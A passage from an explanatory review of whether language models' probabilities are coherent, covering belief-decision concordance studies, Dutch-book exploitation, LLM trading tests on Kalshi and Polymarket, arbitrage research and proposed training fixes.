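The researchers first used a set of training cases to learn how each model's answers varied with its belief. For each new case, they inferred the belief from the three probability reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred the belief from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They scored these predictions by concordance, the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order. Suppose a model accepts a bet in two cases, where the predicted chances of acceptance were 0.9 and 0.6, and declines it in two others, where they were 0.7 and 0.2. Matching each acceptance with each refusal gives four pairs. The predictions order every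 pair correctly except 0.6 and 0.7, so the concordance is 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would score 1.

The most capable of the nine models reached concordances between 0.8 and 0.95, while weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions. Beyond the inferred belief, the decisions of highly capable models added very little information about the true outcomes, which supports the idea that random variation caused some of the failures in the diagnosis tests.

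In a separate essay, Wilder argues that attributing beliefs to a system is useful if knowing them helps predict what the system will do next. By that standard, the results are good evidence that capable models have beliefs about these cases. They are not evidence that those beliefs are coherent, because Smolin and Wilder never asked about both an event and its negation, or about both a conjunction and its parts.

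### Saying 60% and refusing a good bet

Concordance also ignores scale. Smolin and Wilder ask what to make of a model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. By its own number, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so the refusal contradicts the stated probability. Whether the 60% is still informative depends on what the model does at other probabilities. Here are two imaginary models that each receive the same bet on five events:

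| Stated probability | Average gain from the bet | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.10 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 45% | 0.35 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 60% | 0.80 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 75% | 1.25 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 90% | 1.70 | Accepts | Refuses |

Each model's choices conflict with its stated probabilities on two of the five bets. But Model 1 takes only the bets it rates most probable, which gives it a concordance of 1. It chooses as though it needed a probability of around 70% before taking a bet that should require 33%. Model 2's concordance is only 0.33. A test like Pal and colleagues', which counts conflicting choices, would give the two models the same score, while Smolin and Wilder's would distinguish them.

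Real choices are less clear-cut, so Smolin and Wilder assume that the chance of accepting rises gradually with belief:

log-odds of accepting = α + β × log-odds of the belief

The slope β is positive, and the model is equally likely to accept or refuse a bet when the log-odds of its belief equal −α/β. If this happens at a belief of 70% and β is 4, the model accepts about 15% of the time when its belief is 60% and about 90% of the time when its belief is 80%.

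Smolin and Wilder estimated these switching points from real answers and found that weaker models' switching points often differed across the three descriptions of the same choice. These models often had to be more confident to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about thresholds or costs. This might be risk aversion, and the researchers do not rule out that it is rational. The effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose results they show.

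The findings can therefore all be true. A weaker model's answers can follow one underlying belief even when its stated probabilities, bets and other decisions use different scales. The strongest models of 2026 come much closer to using one scale. Pal and colleagues tested older models, and their betting task was harder because the models had to compare an estimate with a changing price. Different scales may not explain all of their results, though, because some models chose the wrong side on most questions.

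### What an opponent can exploit

An opponent who can't see a model's beliefs might ask for its probabilities and calculate a Dutch book from them. This is risky if the bets the model accepts have little to do with the probabilities it states. In the recession example, the forecaster gave a recession a probability of 0.20 and a recession with an interest rate cut 0.30, so the opponent wanted to buy the first contract from her and sell her the second. A model that states the same probabilities might agree to buy the second contract but refuse to sell the first. The opponent would then have 0.30 and owe 1 if a recession and a rate cut both happened, for a loss of 0.70.

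Such a model can still be exploited. The opponent can ignore its stated probabilities and look for its prices by making offers. If he finds that it will pay more for a contract on "A and B" than it charges for one on A, he has a Dutch book without knowing any of its beliefs. This requires the model's choices to be stable, as they largely were across Pal and colleagues' two goals. It also carries some risk, because each offer the model accepts during the search leaves him holding a real bet.

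If the model instead has one belief but is reluctant to bet, the opponent can use its stated probabilities to predict roughly which offers it will accept, once he has learned how large a margin it requires. This margin can protect the model. Suppose it adds 0.06 to its stated probability when selling and subtracts 0.06 when buying. It would sell the recession contract for 0.26 and pay at most 0.24 for the other, so the opponent could no longer make a guaranteed profit. With margins of 0.02, the prices would be 0.22 and 0.28, and he could still make 0.06. Smolin and Wilder only offered bets in favour of an event, so their results don't show whether a model that is reluctant to buy is equally reluctant to sell.

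A capable model that acts on its stated probabilities is the easiest to exploit if those probabilities are incoherent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested coherence separately on the same diagnosis tasks, using the law of total probability. The language models' probabilities typically violated this law by much more than those of a simple statistical predictor, and models that did well on the decision tests were not necessarily more coherent.

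The opponent would still do better to offer each bet in a separate session, because models are often more coherent when they can see related questions together. But separate sessions make a model less predictable. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. The probability an opponent gets in one session is therefore only an estimate of the price he will be offered in the next.

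## Model-driven trading on prediction markets

Open orders on an exchange are public, so an opponent can look up a model's prices instead of estimating them. Language models already trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes a 2026 record of 3,505 user-funded accounts in which an Alibaba model traded 12 cryptocurrencies for three weeks. On a prediction market, where people trade contracts on events, a model with incoherent probabilities could lose money by posting contradictory prices that someone else trades against, or by acting on contradictory beliefs at prices other people have set.

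### Contracts, order books and fees

Kalshi is an American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), while Polymarket runs on a blockchain. Both offer "yes" contracts, which pay $1 if an event happens, and "no" contracts, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Traders post offers in an order book, a list of resting buy and sell orders by price (Dubach 2026, *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*). The bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the spread is the difference between them.

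A yes and a no contract together always pay $1, so buying no at $0.50 is equivalent to selling yes at $0.50. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) explains that Polymarket therefore treats orders for the two as one book. If the bid for yes is $0.50 and the ask is $0.52, buying both contracts costs $1.02, and the extra $0.02 is the spread.

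New contracts appear when one buyer's bid for yes and another's bid for no add up to $1. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one person bids $0.60 for yes and another bids $0.40 for no. Polymarket locks up the combined $1 and gives each person the contract they bid for. Anyone who holds one yes and one no contract can return the pair for $1. On Kalshi, a trader gets out of a yes position by buying no, and the exchange then pairs the two contracts and pays out $1, which traders call netting.

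Kalshi's general trading fee, as set out in a filing with the CFTC, is:

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent

Here C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars. The fee for a hundred contracts is $1.75 at a price of $0.50 and $0.63 at $0.10. *Public Opinion as an Option* (2026) uses the same formula, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) calculates that the fee averages 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract. That is about six times the average profit per contract that an opponent could guarantee from GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. Traders who post an order and wait for someone to accept it pay less. The trade publication InGame gives their formula, which has 0.0175 in place of 0.07.

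Polymarket charged nothing for most of its history. According to the analytics firm Oddpool, it introduced fees on some cryptocurrency contracts in early 2026 and extended them to eleven categories on 30 March. An undated version of Polymarket's *Trading Fee Schedule* sets the fee for accepting an order at 0.10% of the purchase price. InGame (2026) compared American platforms in late August and found that Polymarket was the cheapest regulated exchange for most trade sizes.

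### When a model posts the prices

In the recession example, a forecaster sold a contract on a recession for $0.20 and bought one on a recession with an interest rate cut for $0.30. To collect the $0.10 difference from a model on an exchange, an opponent needs four things:

- The model must be offering to sell the recession contract and to buy the other one. Offers on the opposite sides are no use to him.
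- The exchange must list both contracts, with rules that settle them consistently.
- The model must offer enough contracts at those prices. If it will sell 500 of one but buy only 20 of the other, he can guarantee a profit on only 20.
- His costs must be smaller than the gap. Kalshi's fees on these two contracts would total about 2.6 cents, which leaves him 7.4.

He also has to wait for his money. To sell a contract he doesn't own, he buys the no side, here for $0.70. He therefore pays $0.90 plus fees for the two contracts and gets back at least $1 when they settle. If that takes a year, his guaranteed return is about 8% after fees.

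The settlement rules can ruin the trade. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026) points out that each Polymarket contract has its own rules and its own source for deciding the outcome. Saguillo and colleagues mention a 2024 chess championship that ended with two winners, although Polymarket's system allowed only one. The opponent may also complete one of his two trades and find that the other offer has gone.

Inconsistent bids for yes and no on the same event are harder to exploit because both contracts trade in the same order book. Suppose a model bids $0.60 for yes and $0.55 for no. The second bid is equivalent to an offer to sell yes at $0.45, so the model's two orders cross, and the exchange can match them before anyone else profits. But if the model posts them one at a time, an opponent can accept the first before the second appears. The opponent sells yes to the model at $0.60, later buys it back at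 $0.45, and keeps $0.15 before fees.

He may not need to notice the contradiction. If other people are trading yes at $0.51, the model's bid for yes is $0.09 too high and its bid for no is $0.06 too high. The two errors add up to $0.15 at any market price. Ordinary traders can each accept whichever bid looks too high and together make the same money, though without a guarantee. In a busy market, then, a model with incoherent prices loses money because they are bad prices. A guaranteed profit matters more for obscure contracts, where nobody knows the right price and the model may be the only one quoting.

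### When a model trades at other people's prices

Now suppose a trading bot believes an event has a 0.60 chance of happening and a 0.55 chance of not happening. It finds yes on sale for $0.52 and no for $0.50. Both look cheap, so it buys both:

| | Yes | No | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot's probability | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Price | $0.52 | $0.50 | $1.02 |
| Gain the bot expects | $0.08 | $0.05 | $0.13 |
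| Result if the event happens | $0.48 | −$0.50 | −$0.02 |
| Result if it doesn't | −$0.52 | $0.50 | −$0.02 |

On a hundred pairs, the bot loses $2.00 to the spread and another $3.50 to Kalshi's fees. Nobody set out to exploit it, and the two sellers may never learn that they sold to the same trader.

The loss per pair depends on the market's costs, not on how incoherent the bot is. A bot that assigned 0.90 to each side would also lose $0.02 per pair before fees, though it might buy more pairs because the apparent gain is larger. Probabilities that total less than 1 cause the same kind of loss by leading the bot to sell both sides.

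Buying both sides is also an extreme case. If the bot asks its model only about yes, it gets 0.60 and buys yes. If it asks only about the negation, it gets 0.55, which implies 0.45 for yes, and buys no. If the true probability is 0.51, either purchase loses an average of 1 cent to the spread and 1.75 cents to Kalshi's fee. Incoherence therefore harms this bot mainly by making fairly priced contracts look mispriced, so it trades too often and pays the spread and fee each time.

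### Which safeguards work

The simplest fix for a single event is to ask the model only for the probability of yes and subtract it from 1 to get the probability of no. If the bot's probability for yes is above 0.52, its probability for no is below 0.48, so it will never buy both at these prices. The forecast can still be wrong. A more careful method is to ask both questions and average the two resulting estimates for yes, which gives 0.525. The apparent gain is then half a cent, less than the fee, so the bot wouldn't trade.

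Netting doesn't prevent the loss, because Kalshi pays the bot only $1 for a pair that cost $1.02, and the bot can then use that cash to repeat the mistake. Checking the expected gain before each trade wouldn't help either, because the bot expects gains of $0.08 and $0.05, which both exceed the fees.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them trade with real money. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market, and trades it couldn't afford were blocked. A position limit like this limits the damage from one bad forecast but protects less against several related ones. On 11 February 2026, one model lost 9% of its account in a few hours when several correlated positions lost value together.

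Related contracts can also defeat the one-probability rule. Suppose a bot gives a candidate a 0.50 chance of winning an election and a 0.55 chance of winning by more than five points, which breaks the conjunction rule. It buys no on the win for $0.47 and yes on the big win for $0.50, and expects to collect $1.05 for its $0.97. But these two contracts can never both pay:

| Result | No on a win | Yes on a big win | Total payout |
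|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate loses | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Wins by five points or less | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wins by more than five points | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The bot can gain at most $0.03 before fees, so it loses money after paying Kalshi's fees of about $0.035. Kalshi won't net the contracts against each other because they belong to different markets. To catch this mistake, the bot would have to check all its probabilities for the election together before trading.

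### Seven models on Polymarket's order books

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) simulated trading by seven models at the prices available on Polymarket between 6 and 12 February 2026. Each model received recent news, the contract rules and the order book, and could skip events. The simulation spent up to $10 per trade, in proportion to the model's stated confidence, and held each contract until it settled.

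| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 85.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 85.5% | 6.2% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 87.1% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.5% | 83.8% | −11.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 86.2% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 83.6% | −17.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.6% | 80.8% | −25.2% |

Overconfidence looks like the main cause of the losses. All seven models were right less often than their confidence implied, so they would have paid too much for many contracts. Bet sizes don't seem to be the cause, because every model did better with bets scaled to its confidence than with equal bets. Fees don't seem to be the cause either, because Cheng and colleagues' formula doesn't deduct them and Polymarket wasn't yet charging them on most contracts.

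They didn't test coherence, but GPT-OSS-120B allows a rough comparison. It was the most coherent of the fifteen models in Andrews and Sarkar's stock test, but it had the second-worst return here. The tasks are very different, but the model's coherence in the stock test didn't guarantee profits on prediction markets.

The two gains may be luck. MiMo's average return per trade was 0.02 times the standard deviation of its returns, and Gemini's was 0.01. With about 5,200 predictions per model, that ratio would have to be about 0.027 to be significant at the 5% level, even if every prediction led to an independent trade. The losses of Grok, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax were far too consistent for luck to be a likely explanation.

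Each model also labelled its trades by strategy. The trades labelled "arbitrage" lost money for six of the seven models. DeepSeek used the label on 15% of its trades and lost 35.4% on them. A complete arbitrage can't lose, so these models either misused the word or bought only part of the necessary set of contracts. The returns of the two profitable models shrank sharply when Cheng and colleagues raised the maximum trade from $10 to $1,000, because the models used up the cheapest offers and had to pay more.

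### Six models with $10,000 each

Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes in a fixed selection of markets. All six lost money:

| Model | Trades | Winning share of settled positions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% |
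| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% |

Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were about the weather, so this was largely a test of weather forecasting. Zhang and colleagues rank accuracy first among the reasons for success, followed by betting more on correct predictions and limiting bets on uncertain ones. The table supports this only weakly, because the rank correlation between its last two columns is 0.66, which isn't significant for six models. A model with a low winning share can also still be profitable, since a contract bought for $0.10 needs to win only slightly more than 10% of the time to make a profit.

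Trading costs may have mattered more than this ranking suggests. The models sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, and most lost money on these early sales. Zhang and colleagues say spreads are often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at $0.50 and immediately sells at $0.48 loses 2 cents to the spread and about 3.5 cents to Kalshi's fees, a total of 11% of its stake. A model that did this twice with all its money would lose about a fifth of it, even if its forecasts were no worse than the market's. The published results don't separate these costs from losses from wrong predictions.

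The same models traded on Polymarket from 9 February to 9 March, choosing from all its markets, and lost an average of only 1.1%. Polymarket's lower fees may have helped, but the models also traded much less there, and one didn't trade at all. Four newer models traded with simulated money for three days, which is too short a period to tell whether they trade better than the earlier ones.

### Forecasts, sizes and misread numbers

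*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed past markets using the same forecasts each time, and varied only how a program chose trades, sized them and limited risk. These changes improved the results considerably, though the sample was modest. So two bots with equally coherent forecasts can end up with very different balances.

In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed four Kalshi episodes about cryptocurrency, weather and sport, including fees. They compared random trading, a small OpenAI model and a simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average. They found that indiscriminate trading can do badly because of transaction costs and settlement losses, while a rule that takes fees into account can remain competitive in volatile markets.

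Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested calibration without any trading. Five models answered 300 Kalshi questions, giving a yes or no and then a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer was yes. Nel reports that all five were overconfident and that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than someone who always forecast the overall share of yes outcomes, 40%. But the other models seem to have misread the instructions:

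| Model | Answered "no" | Gave yes less than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 times | 177 times |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 times | 117 times |
| Kimi K2 | 211 times | 70 times |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 204 times | 42 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 times | 1 time |

GPT-5.2 probably reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so "no" with a 90 meant a 10% chance of yes. If so, its poor calibration score is mostly an artefact of reading the number as the probability of yes, and the scores of Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek are doubtful too. A trading bot that misread the number in the same way would buy yes on an event the model had rated unlikely, and would lose money even if the model's forecasts were coherent and accurate.

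*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) presents Prophet Arena, which gives every model the same information about live events and collects probabilities before the outcomes are known. Its 1,367 resolved events include 72,136 markets, or about 53 per event. Groups of this size would suit a test of whether a model's probabilities are coherent as well as accurate.

### Who collects when real prices conflict

Prices from human traders can also be incoherent, and other traders profit from them. Saguillo and colleagues searched Polymarket's records for markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025, and estimated that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage:

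| Trade | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying yes and no on one outcome for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling yes and no on one outcome for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying yes on every possible outcome | $11.1 million |
| Buying no on every possible outcome | $17.3 million |
| Selling yes or no on every possible outcome | $0.6 million |
| Combining two logically related markets | $0.1 million |

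These gaps can arise even when no individual trader is incoherent. Suppose an election has three candidates, and three people offer yes contracts on them for $0.30, $0.32 and $0.35. Each offer may be reasonable by itself, but a buyer can take all three for $0.97 and collect $1 whoever wins. The buyer would make the same $0.03 if one model had posted all three offers, and wouldn't need to know that the seller was a model.

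The small profit from related markets matters for the conjunction fallacy, since "A" and "A and B" would normally be separate markets. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search for related pairs and confirmed only 13 by hand, all about the 2024 American election. They looked only at markets with the same topic and closing date, so they may have missed some pairs. Still, both contracts may rarely be available to a model that overrates conjunctions.

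The $39.6 million probably overstates risk-free profit. Saguillo and colleagues grouped trades made up to about an hour apart, so their count could include a trader who bought "yes", saw its price rise and then bought "no" at a lower price, even though that trader risked the price moving the other way between the two purchases.

Gebele and colleagues used a much stricter method for events with several outcomes and found only $1.12 million in profit across events listed up to the end of 2025. Almost all of it, $1.086 million, came from a conversion that Polymarket offers. In a three-candidate race, a no contract on A and a no contract on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a yes contract on C. Polymarket will immediately exchange the two no contracts for the cash and the yes contract. If the two no contracts cost $1.28 and the yes contract sells for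 $0.31, a trader makes $0.03 without waiting for the election. The researchers counted only conversions in which the trader had acquired the contracts within about ten seconds.

Polymarket does not offer the reverse exchange, so someone who buys "yes" on every candidate must usually hold the set until the result. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found that underpriced "no" contracts were much rarer than underpriced "yes" contracts, and the limited evidence suggests they also disappeared faster. A model that sold "no" contracts too cheaply would therefore probably lose money quickly.

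Within a single market, such errors have become rare. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examined over 75 million order-book snapshots for 173 basketball games in February and March 2026 and found only seven usable arbitrage opportunities in 3,042 markets. A bot that buys both yes and no will therefore almost always pay at least $1 for the pair.

### No documented case so far

None of these studies reports a trader who profited from a language model's incoherence. The arbitrage studies identify traders by their blockchain addresses, which don't show whether the losing side was using a model. The trading tests identify the models but don't report checking whether their trades contradicted one another. Nobody has collected the guaranteed profits calculated from stock forecasts and from Paleka and colleagues' ten checks.

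Zhang and colleagues' records could show whether models lose money in this way, since they include 2,916 trades along with the models' reasoning. Pairs of yes and no that cost a model more than $1 are weak evidence on their own, because most were probably reasonable trades. For example, a trader might buy yes for $0.52, then get out after bad news by buying no for $0.70, for a total of $1.22. Better evidence would be a model buying both sides for more than $1 within a single trading cycle, with no new information in between.

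## Whether training can make models coherent

If a model never produced contradictory probabilities, a trading bot using it would not need safeguards against them. Developers could try to train models to be coherent. However, large language models are first trained to predict the next word of existing text, and some researchers think any system that works by predicting words will contradict itself, regardless of its size or how much text it was trained on.

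### Choosing the likeliest number

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, points out that a model asked for a probability predicts which number is likeliest to follow the question. That is a different task from estimating how likely the event is. He imagines a model torn between three views about two events, A and B, that can't both happen:

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
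| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. If the model always writes the most likely number, it answers 30% for A and 40% for B, as in view 1. But views 2 and 3 both give 30% for "A or B", and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds view 1's 0.4, so the model answers 30%, although its answers for A and B require 70%. In Goldstein's imaginary casino, where each winning bet pays $100, the model would buy a bet on A for $30, buy one on B for $40 and sell one on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel out, so it loses $40 whatever happens.

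A person torn between the same views could average them to get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but this doesn't make their answers coherent, because the three answers may come from different views.

The argument depends on three assumptions:

- **Meaning:** The model's token probabilities respect what sentences mean. For example, "yes" is as probable after a question as "no" is after the opposite question.
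- **Uncertainty:** The model is unsure which number to write. If view 1 had a weight above one half, all three answers would follow it and agree.
- **Separate sessions:** The model can't see its other answers. If it could see that it had said 30% and 40%, it could be certain that the next number should be 70%.

Goldstein expects the uncertainty to persist because text about likelihoods contains many conflicting opinions, and because training usually penalises extreme predictions. This assumption seems the weakest of the three for current models. After the first stage of training, developers reward models for good answers, and reasoning models can weigh several views before they write a number. Such a model could average the views and be almost certain of "21%" by the time it answers. Goldstein considers a model that does this averaging internally, but his reply concerns training to imitate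 text and doesn't obviously apply to training with rewards.

The stock forecasts of Andrews and Sarkar also suggest that his mechanism is not the main cause of incoherence. If a model sampled from the three views, its average answers over many sessions would approach 21%, 25% and 46%, so averaging would make its answers coherent. But GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers, and averaging helped only modestly. The model seems to have been fairly confident in its answers even though they conflicted.

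Goldstein applies the same reasoning to choices. A model with several conflicting rankings of three actions can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and might pay a small fee for each swap indefinitely. He suggests that people could one day drain the resources of a hostile AI system in this way. He acknowledges that a system with access to its earlier choices can avoid this by making its later ones agree with them.

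### Probabilities of sentences

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, start from the fact that a language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the strings of text it could write. Suppose it gives "It will rain" 0.6, "It will not rain" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. The two sentences about rain total 0.9, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation should total 1. Logical truths are a bigger problem, because each should have a probability of 1, but only one string can.

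This proves that models are incoherent only if the probability of writing a sentence is the model's degree of belief in it, which is a strong assumption. If a model gives 0.6 to rain and 0.3 to no rain, the remaining 0.1 may belong to unrelated sentences, and ignoring those leaves two thirds for rain and one third against. Stated probabilities avoid this problem, since a model can write "100%" after any number of logical truths. Asher and Bhar also define "strong hallucinations" as significant departures from any coherent distribution, but the argument about negation shows only that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to less than 1, perhaps by a tiny amount.

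Another argument is that long chains of reasoning must eventually go wrong, because every step has a probability below 1. If each step has a probability of 0.99, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of only 0.37. But that is the probability of one exact text, and other correct texts may account for much of the remaining 0.63.

Their remedy is to have a program handle negation instead of the model. The program subtracts the model's probability for the positive sentence from 1, much as a trading bot can ask only about "yes". They report that this raised accuracy by 13% on one set of inference problems containing negations and by 91% on another. They also describe a similar way to handle "and" and "if". The program guarantees coherence for the operations it handles, but the model itself is no more coherent than before.

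### Two authors, two styles

A theorem in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Daniel Dragonevskiy's September 2026 preprint, needs fewer assumptions about what a belief is. Suppose two authors each wrote half of a model's training text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and casually 30%, while the second does the reverse.

After a formal opening, there is a 70% chance that the first author is writing, so the best possible next-word predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7. After a casual opening, it gives the same claim a probability of 0.3. An opponent can sell the model a contract on the claim for 0.7 after a formal opening and buy one from it for 0.3 after a casual one. The opponent gains 0.4 per pair of contracts, or 0.2 per contract traded, whether or not the claim is true. Using a larger model and more data would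 only bring the model's probabilities closer to 0.7 and 0.3.

One objection is that a predictor whose answers vary with the style of the question is not being irrational, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this for the training text, but replies that a user's style is not evidence about whether a claim is true. For example, how formally someone asks whether a bridge is safe has no bearing on its safety. Next-word training never compares the model's answers to differently styled versions of a question, so it does not push the model to make them match. Dragonevskiy concludes that training needs an extra term that makes this comparison.

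The reply is convincing when the difference in wording is clearly irrelevant, but someone has to decide which differences are irrelevant. The optimistic note in some of Andrews and Sarkar's prompts, for instance, was a borderline case. The theorem also describes a perfect imitator of text, while developers already train models to do more than imitate. The theorem shows that training a model to predict the next word isn't enough to make it coherent, but it doesn't show that a finished model must be incoherent.

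It also leaves much of the known incoherence unexplained. Within either style, the predictor's answers are coherent, since it gives the claim and its denial 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.7. But models contradicted themselves on the 14 stock questions, which all used the same format, and on many other tests that also kept to one format. Dragonevskiy attributes such contradictions to the models' limited abilities.

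### Models that trained on their own writing

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, had already trained small models to become more coherent. They invented a language in which every sentence places one of 200 items before or after another. Fifteen simulated authors wrote texts in it. Each author's beliefs were consistent, but they agreed on only part of the order. The researchers produced 60 collections of 100,000 texts and trained a separate model on each. To measure a model's belief, they hid the word for "before" or "after" in a sentence and recorded the probability the model gave each word.

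The models were inconsistent even though every author was consistent. Betz and Richardson mention a possible reason from voting theory. If one author ranks three items A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. A model that follows the majority on each question will contradict itself, as Goldstein's model did with its cycle of preferences.

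The researchers then trained the models on their own writing. A model started from statements it strongly believed, wrote continuations, and trained on the ones it rated most probable, mixed with sentences from the original texts. Its beliefs gradually became more coherent over 300 rounds. When the researchers later introduced a fact that contradicted something all the texts' authors had believed, this self-training also helped the model adjust its related beliefs.

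This counts against the idea that a word predictor can't acquire coherent beliefs, because self-training still consists of predicting missing words. It doesn't refute Goldstein's argument, which is about the numbers a model writes, because these models wrote no numbers. The invented language also has no words for "and" or "or", so the experiment couldn't test the conjunction rule.

### Correcting answers afterwards

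Correcting a model's answers would take fewer resources than training it. Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that does this. It takes a question, generates related ones, gets an ordinary model's forecasts for all of them, and calculates the prices at which an opponent would make the largest guaranteed profit. Those prices are coherent, so the program uses the one for the original question as its forecast. In the earlier example, where a model gave A a probability of 0.5 and "not A" 0.6, its forecast for A would be 0.449.

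The program's answers can still conflict with one another. Suppose a model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The program combines the first two numbers to answer the original question, giving about 0.55, and the last two to answer the paraphrase, giving about 0.65. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to its own output up to four times. The computation grows quickly, because each round doubles the number of forecasts, and four rounds on negation take 16 forecasts for one answer.

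With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, the corrections improved consistency most on negation, less on paraphrases and least on the law of total probability. More rounds of correction generally helped, and correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But the gains did not reliably extend to accuracy or to checks the program hadn't targeted.

That may seem to conflict with the theorem of Predd and colleagues that some coherent forecast always scores better than an incoherent one. But the theorem concerns the total score for a set of questions, not the score for each. Suppose the program changes 0.50 for A and 0.60 for "not A" to 0.45 and 0.55, and A happens:

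| Question | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2500 | 0.3025 |
| Not A | 0.3600 | 0.3025 |
| Average | 0.3050 | 0.3025 |

The average improves slightly, but a benchmark that asks only about A would record a worse forecast.

Dragonevskiy found a similarly mixed result after moving a small model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that asked the same thing in two formats. Making two answers agree adds no information if the model is only guessing.

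Another method that takes little compute is to ask a model for several estimates in one reply and average them. In one of Jhang's examples, a man named Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide to birds. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol put the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave numbers from 0.5% to 5% that averaged 1.925%, almost the same as its single estimate.

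The technique had no confirmed effect on conjunction judgements in any of the models for which Jhang planned such a test. Across 45 planned tests covering several kinds of bias, only one showed an effect clearly larger than the minimum size of interest Jhang had set in advance, and that effect was harmful. In that test, prompts reported that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking GPT-OSS-120B for five estimates increased its average error on these questions by about 10 percentage points.

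The same study gives some encouraging evidence about newer models and the conjunction fallacy. Jhang wrote 20 new character sketches in the style of the Linda problem and asked models for each probability separately. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-reasoning setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the conjunction lower on average than the less fitting event alone, which is consistent with the conjunction rule. Individual items may still have violated the rule, but these models did not show the strong human tendency to rate the conjunction higher.

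### Penalising exploitable answers

Developers could also penalise a model during training whenever its answers would let an opponent make a guaranteed profit. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using such penalties alongside rewards for accuracy and helpfulness. The penalties can't replace those rewards, because a model can be coherent and still have false beliefs or bad values.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their linear program to set the reward in training. It scores a whole set of answers exactly, which might make training less noisy than relying on a second model's estimate of how good an answer is, as many methods do. They also suggest encouraging models to consider related events before answering, because asking the stock questions together had worked so well. They did not train a model in either way.

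Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) present the benchmark CoherenceBench in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Models gave logically easier questions a lower confidence than harder ones 31% of the time, like someone who is surer of the year of a battle than of the century. Common methods for improving calibration left such violations unchanged, which fits Kato's example of the rain forecaster who is calibrated but incoherent.

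Another version of the work, *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, adds a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises a model for four kinds of Dutch book. Models trained this way were more coherent than models trained to minimise their Brier scores, including on questions unlike those in training. But the method rewards coherence, so this comparison doesn't show that the training produces better forecasts.

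### Dragonevskiy's training runs

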